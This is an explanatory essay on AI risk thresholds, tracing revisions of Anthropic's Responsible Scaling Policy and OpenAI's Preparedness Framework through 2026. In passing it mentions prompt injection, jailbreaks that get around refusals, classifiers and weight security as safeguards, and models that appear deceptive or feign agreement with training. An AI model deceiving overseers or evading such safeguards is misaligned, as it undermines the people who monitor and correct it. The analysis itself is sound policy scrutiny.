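# Fixed reference points and thresholds set in advance for judging AI risk

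## Why judgments of AI risk drift, and how a fixed reference point could help

A fixed reference point for judging AI risk is a dated standard against which people compare later AI systems. It may be a level of ability described in advance, a measurement repeated over years, a baseline year or a written forecast. Fixed reference points matter most for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, train these models and replace them with stronger ones every few months. Before a release, a company typically tests whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon, break into computer networks or automate AI research. Someone then has to decide whether the results are acceptable, and the decision depends a good deal on what they compare the model with.

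Developers often reason in terms of marginal risk, the risk that a model adds beyond a chosen baseline. GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* gives examples of such baselines: the world at an earlier date, the company's own previous model, or a competitor's model. The previous model is the easiest comparison. This approach makes sense because catastrophes are rare and the evidence about them is thin, so nobody can reliably estimate a model's absolute risk, but testers can measure the difference between two models. However, if reviewers approve each release because it is only slightly more dangerous than the one before, then after ten releases the world has taken on all ten increases in risk without anyone having approved, or even considered, the total.

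*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* applies this argument to developers' own policies, under which the risk each model adds may look acceptable while the combined risk becomes unacceptable. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls it a "slippery slope" to clear an open-weights model, one that anybody can download and run, by comparing it with the company's previous open release. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) warns of a "boiling frog" dynamic across the industry.

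This tendency is called a shifting baseline, a term from fisheries research, where younger people may take depleted stocks as normal. Soga and Gaston (2024), in *Global synthesis indicates widespread occurrence of shifting baseline syndrome*, reviewed 73 studies of how people of different ages perceive their environment. Older people held the higher baseline in 55 of the 64 measures that showed a clear direction, though this count ignores the size of each difference. People can also miss gradual change within seconds. Frey, Koenig and colleagues (2024), in *A novel, semi-automatic procedure for generating slow change blindness stimuli*, showed people 20-second cartoons in which a large central object gradually changed color while other details changed quickly. Viewers reliably missed the slow change, even though they had been told to look for changes. *A New Explanation for the Frog-in-the-Pan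 Phenomenon* describes an economic game in which players raised their contributions to a common fund by 2.86 when a subsidy jumped, but by only 0.73 when it rose progressively. Unlike AI evaluators, the people in these studies had no written record to consult, so the studies make drift in AI policy plausible but don't show that it occurs.

Judgments of risk drift in organizations too. The sociologist Diane Vaughan's idea of the "normalization of deviance" is that an organization that relaxes a safety rule and gets away with it comes to treat the relaxed rule as normal, until there is an accident like the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. Johann Rehberger applied this idea to AI in an essay that the programmer Simon Willison discussed in December 2025. Willison was worried about prompt injection, in which text planted by an attacker hijacks a model, and wondered whether anyone would care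 about it without a headline-grabbing loss.

Still, gradual progress can give people and institutions time to adapt. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay that treats AI like earlier general-purpose technologies, discusses whether progress will be slow enough for that. People may grow calmer about a capability because they have learned to manage it, or merely because they have got used to it. These two cases are hard to tell apart, so it helps to write down beforehand what would count as alarming.

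### Four kinds of fixed reference point

The most demanding remedy is to set a threshold in advance and attach a consequence to reaching it. For example, OpenAI's policy on severe risks, the Preparedness Framework, sets a "High" threshold for biology and chemistry. A model reaches it when it can give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat, and OpenAI commits to not releasing such a model until safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk.

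METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) records that the same threshold measures a model's help against the "baseline of tools available in 2021". Under OpenAI's wording, a new model cannot count as below the threshold merely because it is only a little more useful to a poisoner than last year's model was.

A long-running measurement records results over time without committing anyone to act on them. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, maintains one called the time horizon, which is the length of task a model completes at a given success rate. METR measures that length by how long the task takes skilled people, so models released years apart can be compared on one scale.

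A written forecast records what its author expected, so nobody has to rely on the author's memory later. For example, a 2025 post on the Effective Altruism Forum is titled *On January 1, 2030, there will be no AGI*. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means roughly a system that matches people across most intellectual work. When the date arrives, people may well still disagree about whether some system counts as AGI.

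### The parts of an if-then commitment

A threshold with a consequence is usually an if-then commitment. *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Karnofsky, 2024) describes the general pattern: if a model has capability X, safeguards Y must be in place, and the developer delays release or further development until they are. Karnofsky helped METR develop the idea in 2023. He discloses that he is married to Anthropic's president and, through her, has financial exposure to both Anthropic and OpenAI. Companies put these commitments in frontier safety frameworks, which are published policies that link capability thresholds to safeguards. Twelve companies had one by December 2025.

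The capability in Karnofsky's worked example is advising a malicious person through making and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. The person would have a college education and perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no deep expertise. A model crosses the line if its advice gives that person a substantial chance of success, for instance above 10%.

To test whether a model helps novices make a chemical or biological weapon, testers would ideally give them basic equipment and the model, then compare them with a control group that lacked the model. Nobody can run that experiment, since success would mean releasing a weapon. Testers instead use laboratory tasks with a harmless substitute or, far more often, questions about chemistry and biology. A model that fails easy tests is probably a long way from the threshold, but passing them doesn't show whether it has reached it. *A Sketch of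 Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024) therefore proposes "limit evals", the hardest tests that anyone could in principle run within a year or so. If a model does well on those, the developer should assume a strong possibility that it has the capability and act accordingly. A commitment can also include a buffer that requires safeguards once tests suggest the threshold is near.

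In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria and found that executives usually have final authority. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decisions, including whether to accept any remaining risk. In the version of Anthropic's policy that they scored, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer decide. Naver, a South Korean internet company, is unusual in giving final authority to its board or the board's risk committee.

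In Karnofsky's example, the developer may release the model only where a determined user would reliably fail to get the dangerous advice from it. The developer must also protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft, because a thief can undo the training that makes the model refuse.

If the safeguard is not ready, the strict version bars the developer from releasing the model or even storing it, which probably means pausing development at the first warning signs. METR found conditions for halting release in nine of the twelve frameworks and conditions for halting development in eight. But the wording is often soft. Most frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for steps like a pause, according to Stelling and colleagues.

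Some commitments also include an escape clause, which releases the developer under stated conditions, typically when a less careful rival is about to build something stronger. *Challenges in Creating "If-Then Commitments" for Extreme Security* (Painter, 2025) describes an early proposal under which the developer could continue but would have to tell the authorities that the overall risk was intolerable and call for state intervention. Such a clause addresses a real problem, since a developer that stops alone may only hand the lead to a less careful one. But it also makes a supposedly fixed threshold depend on what competitors do, which can change.

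This arrangement is attractive because people who disagree about the pace of AI can all accept it. Those who expect no dangerous capability for decades should expect it to require little beyond testing. Painter, METR's policy director, also reports that such policies lead companies to hire for security and safety earlier than they otherwise would, because missing safeguards could one day delay their next model. Such delays may come soon. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), several developers announced in 2025 that new models had set off early-warning alerts, or that they could not rule out that further testing would show that the models had crossed a threshold.

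### How a reference point fails

A threshold does nothing if no adequate test exists, if testers lack access to the model, or if no competent outsider reads the results. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that outside testing depends on companies' voluntary cooperation, and quotes one expert who blames that dependence for short testing windows and limited access. Tests also become less useful as models improve. Painter described research tasks that METR had built to take expert humans eight hours; the models of the time already did about as well as people did in their first two hours. Once models score so high that a test no longer distinguishes between them, which is called saturation, a developer can no longer cite failed tasks as evidence that a model falls short of the threshold.

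A company may also keep a threshold but change its meaning. Google DeepMind's framework once described a model that accelerated AI research substantially, "e.g. 2x", compared with the rates of 2020–2024. The next version uses "historical rates" as the baseline instead. This baseline has no end date, so it can come to include years when AI had already sped up research. Zhu (2026) points out in *Silent Revision* that the company's announcement described its capability levels as "sharpened".

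A company can also keep a threshold but weaken what it promises to do when the threshold is reached. In February 2025, xAI's framework promised to notify law enforcement immediately in certain cases, but Stelling and colleagues document that by August it said only that the company "may notify" them. Companies have retreated most from promises to pause. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that a review panel for the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk, concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause near specified danger thresholds.

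Finally, a model can cross a threshold that everyone still officially accepts without anyone acting on it. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a post on the forum LessWrong, lists hypothetical triggers that a cautious person might have written in 2020, such as a model that appears deceptive or feigns agreement with its training. It argues that models have since met or nearly met them all, and that development should therefore pause. This is weak evidence of broken promises, because no company made those promises and the author picked the triggers with hindsight. The post is better evidence for the value of writing triggers down in advance.

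### Honest correction and drift

Changing a standard is sometimes the right response to new knowledge. People once assumed that a computer would need general intelligence to play chess. Then programmers built decent chess programs by methods that had little to do with general intelligence, and, as *The AI Progress Paradox* recounts, it became clear that chess was a poor sign of what people cared about. Dropping it as a milestone was therefore justified. *Moving Goalposts*, another LessWrong post, concedes that people are shifting their standards for AGI but partly blames the original definitions, which assumed that intelligence was simpler than it has turned out to be. Karnofsky expected safety thresholds to need similar revision and warned in 2024 that many tests and safeguards could look ill-conceived within a year or two.

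It is hard to tell such learning from mere convenience. A correction is more believable if the developer says what it learned, and if the reason would hold even with no model waiting for release. Timing therefore matters, and so does direction, but loosening does not prove convenience, because if the first drafts were mostly too strict, honest revision would mostly loosen them. Stelling and colleagues add that a company can weaken its public text while improving its internal practice, or the reverse. Without a record of changes and the reasons for them, an outsider can seldom tell whether a revision reflects learning or convenience.

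### What to ask of each case

One threshold in OpenAI's early framework was "meaningfully improved assistance" to someone with basic training. Karnofsky observed that such vague phrases did little harm while models failed even easy tests, because they were far from the threshold on almost any interpretation. As models improve, whether they cross the threshold comes to depend on how its wording is interpreted.

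People can disagree about whether a model has crossed a threshold, even one set in advance. *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes one such dispute, in which OpenAI called the wording of its own framework "ambiguous". The company said certain safeguards applied only to models that also showed long-range autonomy, an ability it had no robust way to evaluate. Two outside critics, Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, found the wording clear. No independent body could settle the dispute before the model's release.

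If a company had to give up little to honor a commitment once it was triggered, that reveals little about how it would treat a more demanding one. The same safeguard can also burden some firms much more than others. Painter mentions an AI developer with about 30 employees that might have to halt its research and put the entire team on security to meet the proposed standard.

Zhu traced 710 commitments through twelve pairs of successive framework versions. Where companies had published some account of a revision, those accounts did not identify 64% of the material changes on a strict reading, and for 30% they did not mention even the general class of commitment. Of the changes to existing commitments, 75% weakened, removed or relocated them. Companies left 70% of weakenings unidentified, compared with 52% of strengthenings. The exact figures deserve some caution because language models did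 the repeat coding and no second person checked it. The figures also don't show anyone's motives. Zhu also examined one revision for which Anthropic had published a redline, a copy with every edit marked. The redline showed all five material changes, while the company's prose summaries left two of them unidentified. An auditor who reads only the latest version would use a baseline that already includes all such changes.

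## Anthropic's promise to pause, from 2023 to 2026

In September 2023 Anthropic became the first AI company to publish a frontier safety framework, which it calls the Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic promised in it to stop building stronger models whenever its safeguards fell behind the models' abilities. It retained some form of that promise through three revisions, then withdrew it in February 2026, before it had ever had to pause.

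### What Anthropic promised in 2023

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023) sorts models into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs, loosely based on the US government's levels for handling dangerous germs. A program that only plays chess is ASL-1. Anthropic put Claude 2, its best model at the time, at ASL-2, the level for models that show early signs of dangerous abilities but are too unreliable to help much with a catastrophe (something like thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage). A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with search engines and textbooks, or if it showed early signs of being able to copy itself and operate alone. Anthropic would then need security good enough that criminals and terrorists would probably fail to steal the model's weights. Before release, world-class experts would also have to try,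 and fail, to get seriously dangerous help from the model.

Anthropic promises, in bold type on the second page, to "pause the scaling" of its models, delay the release of new ones, or both, whenever its ability to build them outstrips its ability to follow the safety procedures for their level. Testers would look for signs of the next level every three months and after every fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure that counts both computing power and better training methods. They would set the tests to trigger early, leaving a sixfold margin in effective compute before models became dangerous.

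If a model triggered a test and the security for the next level was ready, training could continue. Otherwise Anthropic would pause training and work out whether the test had been too strict. If it had, the company would write new tests and update the policy before resuming. If the model was close to the next level, training would stay paused until Anthropic had defined that level and built the security for it. If the model had already gone past that level, Anthropic would lock down access to the weights while executives decided whether to delete them. The company also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. It described the main ASL-3 requirements as "difficult, binding constraints" that might start to matter within a year or two.

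Anthropic left itself two ways out of its promise to pause. The board of directors could amend the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that advises on such changes, as long as the company published the new text before acting on it. Anthropic could also loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state building AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, where AI could help with the defense. Even then, it would act only in consultation with governments and would make its case in public as far as possible. *Responsible Scaling: Comparing Government Guidance and Company Policy*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, calls this "a narrow case". An ordinary competitor with weaker safeguards did not qualify. Anthropic also excluded other companies' language models from its baseline for measuring risk, reasoning that a catastrophic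 danger from their models would not make the same danger acceptable in its own.

### A wider exit in 2024

Version 2.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), which took effect on October 15, 2024, still describes the policy as a "public commitment not to train or deploy" models that could cause a catastrophe without adequate safeguards. If a model needed ASL-3 security that Anthropic did not yet have, the company would pause the training of any model at least as capable. But the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, could now first approve interim measures that gave the same assurance and were quicker to set up. Anthropic would withdraw the model or delete its weights only if those measures failed, which it expected to happen rarely. Version 2.0 also replaced the promise to keep finances ready for a pause with one to "set expectations with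 internal stakeholders" that a pause might come.

The escape clause moved to a footnote and became much broader. It now applied if any other developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent safeguards and in a way that posed a serious risk to the world. It no longer required a rogue state or an imminent catastrophe. When the clause applied, Anthropic might lower its own requirements, because its models would add little to a danger that already existed. If it did, it would have to acknowledge the overall level of risk, including the risk from its own systems, and work hard to persuade the US government to regulate.

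The new version was stricter in one respect, because Anthropic now had to make a positive case that a model was safely below a threshold or else act as though the model had crossed it. Other requirements became looser. In a review of its first year under the policy, which is still on its website (Anthropic, 2026), the company reported a few lapses. It had finished one round of tests three days late, and in one domain it had not designed its tests to establish the sixfold margin. Version 2.0 extended the testing interval to six months and dropped the margin. Anthropic explained that the short interval had led to rushed tests, and that nobody could yet estimate such a margin with confidence. Both reasons are plausible, and the company disclosed the lapses itself, but in both cases it relaxed a requirement just after failing to meet it.

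Anthropic removed another promise in version 2.1, on March 31, 2025. It had originally said that it would define ASL-4, the next level up, before it first trained an ASL-3 model, so an unfinished definition could have been enough to halt training. In the changelog, Anthropic explains that capability thresholds do not fall neatly into numbered levels, and that it makes more sense to reconsider the whole list of thresholds at each upgrade. The summary on Anthropic's website mentions the new duty to reconsider but not the promise it replaced. Two months later, the company released its first model under ASL-3.

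### The ASL-3 safeguards of May 2025

Before that release, Anthropic also narrowed its ASL-3 security standard. In version 2.0, the standard required protecting a model's weights from Anthropic's employees, except for "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Version 2.2, effective May 14, 2025, also excluded sophisticated insiders who had no link to a state. A footnote defined these as people who have standing access to the systems that process model weights, or who can request temporary access. The standard therefore no longer covered the employees best placed to steal a model. Eight days after version 2.2 took effect, Anthropic activated ASL-3 for its new model, Claude Opus 4.

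The changelog entry, reprinted in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), gives a reason unrelated to the release. The danger behind this threshold was that large numbers of people with little expertise would get help with weapons. According to the entry, this is more likely to happen through a jailbreak, a trick that gets around a model's refusals, than through theft. Few employees could steal the weights anyway. The argument is reasonable, but it would have been just as good in October 2024, when Anthropic wrote the stricter wording, and the company does not say what it had learned since then. Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 to work mainly on the policy, adds that colleagues disagreed about what the standard required. Some thought it had to stop even technical staff with authorized access, which he considers unrealistic in the time the company had.

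The activation is the best evidence that a threshold can make a company do substantial work. Under the 2024 rule, it was enough that Anthropic could no longer make a good case that the risk from Claude Opus 4 was low. The company had not shown that the model could help a novice make a weapon. It added classifiers, separate AI systems that screen what users ask and what the model answers, to block help with chemical and biological weapons. It also limited how quickly data could leave its systems, which makes it harder to copy out something as large as a set of weights.

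Much of the effort went into coordination. Engineers had to build the classifiers into the live product and keep them fast and cheap to run. Other staff dealt with customers whose harmless requests had been blocked, ruled on requests for exemptions, and made sure that partners who sold the model on their own platforms ran the same protections. Karnofsky believes that Anthropic would not have made its models this resistant to jailbreaks without something very like the policy, because many of the people involved had other priorities and their own views about what was dangerous. Anthropic (2026) agrees that the policy drove the work and describes the burden on its operations as "reasonable".

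It is less clear how much this improved safety. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong and has criticized Anthropic for years, estimates that someone could get a forbidden answer from nearly any model with about ten hours of effort, which would barely delay a serious weapons project. He allows that this may still satisfy the ASL-3 commitment, and says he has thought about it for only about five hours. A universal jailbreak, which works on any question, is much harder to find; the UK AI Security Institute needed months of work to produce one. Karnofsky himself is unsure whether the result justified the effort, and he worries that the focus on guarding weights drew attention away from duller security improvements.

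Anthropic had amended the ASL-3 standard, and in May 2025 it met the amended version without having to stop training. The episode shows that the company would do months of work to avoid a pause, but it did not test whether the company would have accepted one.

### Version 3.0 and after

On February 24, 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy with a complete rewrite, version 3.0. It separates what the company will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The most demanding safeguards, such as protecting weights from well-resourced state hackers, are now recommendations for the industry, and Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Its stated reason is a collective action problem: if one developer paused while others went ahead, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the one that paused could no longer do safety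 research on the strongest models.

Two promises to delay remain, and both depend on competitors. The first applies if Anthropic has, or will soon have, a model that could roughly double the pace of AI progress, and Anthropic has clear evidence that nobody else is close to one. It must then delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead. The second applies if there is strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or soon will, can make a strong safety argument of its own. Anthropic must then delay until it matches them. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether either condition is met. Neither promise applies in a close race that includes at least one careless developer, which is the situation Anthropic says it is preparing for.

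Williams and Freund's GovAI analysis, *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, describes this as a change of starting point. Under the old policy, Anthropic began with strong safeguards and could lower them if competitors did not follow. Now it begins with weaker ones and will raise them if competitors do, or if it has a clear lead. The ASL-3 protections already in place remain, so the change affects only what Anthropic will do about more capable models.

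In exchange, the company took on new reporting duties. Every three to six months it must publish a Risk Report on the overall danger from its models, including some it uses only internally. If it concludes that the industry is imposing high risk, and goes ahead partly because its own share of that risk is small, it must explain this, and both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve. A separate Frontier Safety Roadmap lists goals for security and other safety work. Anthropic says these are "not hard commitments", but it will grade itself on them publicly and try not to lower a goal merely because it has missed it.

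Anthropic made four smaller revisions between April and July 2026, none of which restored the original promise. In version 3.1, on April 2, it clarified that it could still choose to pause when no commitment required it to. In the July wording of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company goes a little further and says it "would strongly consider pausing" in such cases to make its models safer. That expresses an intention, but any company is already free to pause or consider pausing. Version 3.2, on April 29, gave the Trust the power to request outside reviews of Risk Reports and approve the reviewers. Version 3.3, on May 26, revised the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. Version 3.4, on July 8, reworked the threshold for AI that automates research and guaranteed the full, unredacted Risk Reports to at least 200 employees, whereas version 3.0 had promised them to all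 staff with regular clearance.

### Karnofsky's case for dropping the promise

Karnofsky, who has a financial interest in the company, led the work on version 3.0 and had argued for the change since February 2025. He accepts much of the responsibility for it. He says a voluntary pause by one company was never a main goal when he helped METR develop the idea of such policies in 2023. He wanted companies to feel pressure to build safeguards and governments to have tested practices they could turn into law. In his view, these aims require only a promise that a company would be embarrassed to break, not an unbreakable one.

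Karnofsky first argues that Anthropic could not have met the next set of requirements in time. The company had never fully defined ASL-4 and ASL-5, but people generally took them to mean protecting the weights from state-backed hackers. Anthropic's leaders thought their models might well reach the relevant thresholds within two years. He sees no way to build such security that fast without halting development, possibly for years, or restricting the models severely enough to have a similar effect. Anthropic cites a report by the research organization RAND, which judged the highest level of security "currently not possible" and likely to require help from the national security community. The company adds that it could have defined the higher levels so loosely that it was sure to pass, but this would have defeated their purpose.

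Second, the promise put pressure on the people who judged the models. Everyone involved knew that declaring a model over one of the higher thresholds could force Anthropic to stop, at enormous cost and, Karnofsky believes, with little benefit to the public. That gave them a strong reason to find that a model was below the threshold, or that the safeguards were on track. He does not think the company made any unreasonable calls, but he says he felt the pressure himself. The decisions also appear to have left room for judgment. Two weeks before version 3.0, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating research, but conceded that the decision required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

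This is a serious admission, because an if-then commitment is useless if nobody will report honestly that its condition has been met. But any rule with a heavy penalty gives people a reason to deny that it applies to them, and the usual remedy is to let someone else decide. Under version 2.0, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer made the decision. Anthropic could have kept the penalty and let outsiders decide, but it removed the penalty and requires outside review only when a Risk Report covers an extremely capable model and leaves out important information. Karnofsky replies that hardly any suitable reviewers exist, because they would need expertise and no ties to Anthropic, and many of its employees move in the same circles as people who work on AI safety elsewhere. Anthropic has begun trial reviews, and he hopes that the commitment to require them later will encourage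 organizations to prepare.

Third, Karnofsky describes a wide grey zone, in which a company can no longer show that a model's risk is low but cannot show that it is high either. In 2023 he had imagined something closer to a single line, which a developer would cross early enough to prevent harm and with evidence strong enough to persuade governments to act. In biology, however, Anthropic reports that its models now pass most of the tests it can run quickly, so it cannot confidently claim that they are safe. It supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and stronger models had appeared by the time it ended. Karnofsky expects that a company that paused alone in the grey zone would look alarmist, while its rivals would find it easier to raise money and hire.

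The grey zone was no obstacle in May 2025, however, because Anthropic followed its rule of assuming the worst and adding the safeguards. It becomes an obstacle only when Anthropic can't put the safeguards in place, because assuming the worst then means stopping. Much of the case therefore rests on the first argument and on the judgment that stopping unilaterally would do more harm than good. Karnofsky doesn't rule out that a unilateral pause could someday be right, but he says he cannot specify the circumstances well enough to commit to one in advance.

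He also considered keeping the promise until Anthropic had to invoke its escape clause. He decided against this partly because the company would have been working toward two incompatible plans in the meantime. He also feared that invoking the clause would cause little public alarm and would show other developers that they could discard such commitments as soon as keeping them became inconvenient.

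### The people who relied on it

Many people had understood the promise to be firm. Habryka says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company and that he should hold it to the thresholds. He also cites a public exchange from 2023, in which a skeptic complained that the policy did not make clear when Anthropic would pause. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at the company, answered that the conditions were very clear, quoted the sentence in bold type and called such criticism lazy. Hubinger now says he claimed only that the text was clear, which was true, and never that it could not change. He adds that he had always expected such policies to work by turning into regulation, which now looks unlikely. Habryka replies that a company has not committed to pausing if it can rewrite the commitment whenever it likes. He compares this to a website that promises never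 to share private messages, then edits its privacy policy and shares them.

Habryka agrees with Karnofsky on the facts about security. He had argued for years that no AI company could keep determined state hackers out, and had predicted that Anthropic would change the standard before having to meet it. Anthropic employees told him he lacked the expertise to judge. He thinks their confidence did damage, because some people supported a race against China on the assumption that Anthropic could stop China from stealing the result.

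Other critics say that people chose jobs because of the promise. Karnofsky suspects there is some truth in this but has seen few specifics about who promised what, or who relied on it. But he concedes that the policy gave the impression of a binding commitment and that Anthropic is responsible for that.

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, treats Anthropic's abandoned commitments as a question of trust, separate from whether the new policy is good. The commitments he lists include one not to go ahead if doing so would be dangerous, and he points out that Karnofsky was not at Anthropic when the company made them. Karnofsky can fairly say that his own position has been consistent, and Habryka accepts that it has, but that does not settle what the company owed to people who had listened to its other employees.

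Williams and Freund began with a rather negative view of version 3.0 and ended with a more favorable one. They worry most that Anthropic is now more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. Under the old policy, releasing such a model would have damaged Anthropic's reputation, and pausing would have shown the world that the company took the danger seriously. Acknowledging high risk in a Risk Report and then defending the release will not have the same effect. They also point out that Anthropic still largely assesses its own work, and that if the real problem is collective action, the company should be pushing harder for regulation.

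But they had always doubted that Anthropic would pause. If they were right, the realistic alternative was that Anthropic would keep the promise on paper and then use the escape clause, which would have given it a reason to argue that its models added little risk even when they added a lot. On balance, they prefer a company that is honest about what it will do. This conclusion depends on their forecast that Anthropic would not pause. Anyone who saw even a modest chance that it would has reason to think that dropping the promise lost something a Risk Report cannot replace.

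### Whether the escape clause answers the charge

Anthropic's defenders can say that the promise was always conditional. The company had been free to revise the policy from the start, and from October 2024 it reserved the right, in a footnote, to lower its safeguards if a competitor was careless. On this view, anyone who read the footnote should have known that Anthropic might not pause while its competitors continued.

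That defense fails for the first thirteen months. The 2023 clause covered a global emergency and required consultation with governments, and the same policy rejected the argument that other companies' dangerous models could excuse Anthropic's own. People who relied on the promise then, as the skeptic in Hubinger's exchange was told to, had a much firmer commitment than the 2024 footnote offered.

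The argument that the promise was conditional holds only partly for the later period. The broader clause applied only if a competitor had passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. It also required Anthropic to acknowledge the danger and press the US government to act. Anthropic did not invoke the clause in February 2026. Instead, it removed the promise to prepare for a situation in which a careful developer pauses while others race ahead, which it wrote "has not yet arisen". Anthropic also did not describe the old policy as conditional. It said it had committed to make its own models acceptably safe "without regard to whether other frontier AI developers would do the same".

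A better defense is that Anthropic had always said openly that it could revise the promise. It also explained the change at length and made it before any model had triggered a pause, which is different from reaching the threshold and carrying on anyway. But precommitment is meant to hold a company to a decision that it will later want to escape. Anthropic saw that the promise would probably soon become very hard to keep, and withdrew it. A promise that a company can withdraw at that point protects nobody, even if the company explains its reasons honestly.

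### The same movement at other companies

Anthropic says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of the policy's first version, and that California, New York and the European Union have since begun to require developers to publish such documents. Williams and Freund feared that companies that had modeled their frameworks on Anthropic's would weaken them too, citing version 3.0 as a reason, without adding anything like the Risk Reports.

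The Future of Life Institute's Summer 2026 index found this retreat at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta as well as at Anthropic. Some of the weakening came before Anthropic's version 3.0. xAI had softened its promise to notify law enforcement half a year earlier, and most of the frameworks that Stelling and colleagues scored were already vague about pausing. Anthropic's decision may have made it easier for others to follow, but it did not start the trend. All these companies compete for the same customers and investors, which would push them in the same direction even if none of them were copying Anthropic.

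The companies differed more in how openly they retreated. Anthropic announced its largest change and gave reasons that critics could quote against it. Such openness appears to be unusual. Zhu compared successive frameworks and found that companies' published accounts did not identify most material changes. Karnofsky complains that people treat any loosening of a safety policy as dishonorable, which makes companies afraid to admit mistakes. He has a point about the incentive, since a company that explains why it is dropping a promise invites an argument it might have avoided by changing "will" to "may" in a long document.

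## OpenAI's "Critical" cybersecurity threshold and the release of GPT-6 Astra

No model had triggered Anthropic's promise to pause when the company withdrew it. OpenAI still had a similar promise in force in August 2026, when it concluded that one of its next models, Astra, might have reached the highest level of hacking ability in its safety policy. The policy required OpenAI to halt development until it had worked out what safeguards such a model needed. Twenty-seven days after announcing its concern, OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra.

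### What the framework required

The policy was the second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, dated April 15, 2025. It covers three kinds of ability that OpenAI tracks: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has two thresholds, "High" and "Critical". A model at "High" makes an existing danger considerably worse, and OpenAI must have safeguards ready before releasing it. A model at "Critical" creates a danger with no ready precedent, and OpenAI must have safeguards in place during development, whether or not it plans a release.

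A model reaches OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity if it can do either of two things. The first is to find previously unknown flaws in many well-protected, important systems and build working attacks of every severity on them without human help. The second is to devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target, given only a broad goal. OpenAI says it fears that one person or group could use such a model to cause a catastrophe by breaking into military or industrial systems, or into OpenAI's own.

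The prescribed response is for OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. In 2025 it had no such standard. The framework's appendix lists possible safeguards for High models only, and OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critic's review of the new version, pointed out that the company had not yet figured out what it would do at that level.

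By itself, the halt rule only requires OpenAI to write a standard. But elsewhere in the framework, the company promises that its safeguards will "sufficiently minimize" the risk while it develops a Critical model, so the safeguards have to exist and work. It doesn't say how to measure what is sufficient. The critic complained that the phrase would fit any level of danger.

The limits in the first version, from December 2023, looked firmer but were easier to meet than they seemed. OpenAI graded each model from low to critical, once without safeguards and once with them. It could continue developing a model only if the grade with safeguards was high or lower, and release it only if that grade was medium or lower. To get the grade with safeguards, OpenAI repeated its tests of dangerous abilities on a model trained to refuse. A model that refuses direct requests will score low on these tests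 even if a determined attacker can easily get around its refusals.

OpenAI called this approach flawed when it abandoned it, and the critic agreed. Under the 2025 version, OpenAI examines how well each safeguard works, which is more sensible, but it replaced a fixed ceiling with its own opinion of whether the remaining risk is small enough. OpenAI also dropped its promise to have qualified outsiders audit its grades, a promise the critic says it had never kept. Outside testing now takes place when OpenAI thinks a release warrants it.

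OpenAI also decides for itself whether a model has reached a threshold. Staff run automated tests, with warning scores set in advance, and send the results to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel that the company's leadership appoints. The group weighs the scores alongside other evidence and makes a recommendation. The chief executive or a delegate makes the decision, and can do so without waiting for the group. A board committee can review the decision, and the board can reverse it.

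### The February dispute over the High level

OpenAI's models reached the lower cybersecurity threshold, "High", first. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (December 2025) reported that one model scored 27% on a hacking exercise in August and a later model scored 76% in November. In February 2026, OpenAI released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it classified as High in cybersecurity.

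The framework's requirements for such a model include safeguards against misalignment, meaning the model acting against its developers' intentions. OpenAI must have these in place before it uses the model on a large scale inside the company. Near the start of its safety report on GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI announced that it was activating the associated safeguards. *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* recounts that, on page 29, OpenAI conceded that its measures might not appear to meet the required standard. OpenAI argued that the framework's ambiguous wording required misalignment safeguards only for models with long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a harmful plan over a long period without human direction.

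A watchdog group alleged that the release broke California's new AI safety law, which requires developers to follow the frameworks they publish. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. OpenAI rejected the allegation, according to Nolan (2026) in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*. Nolan thought the case might become the law's first test.

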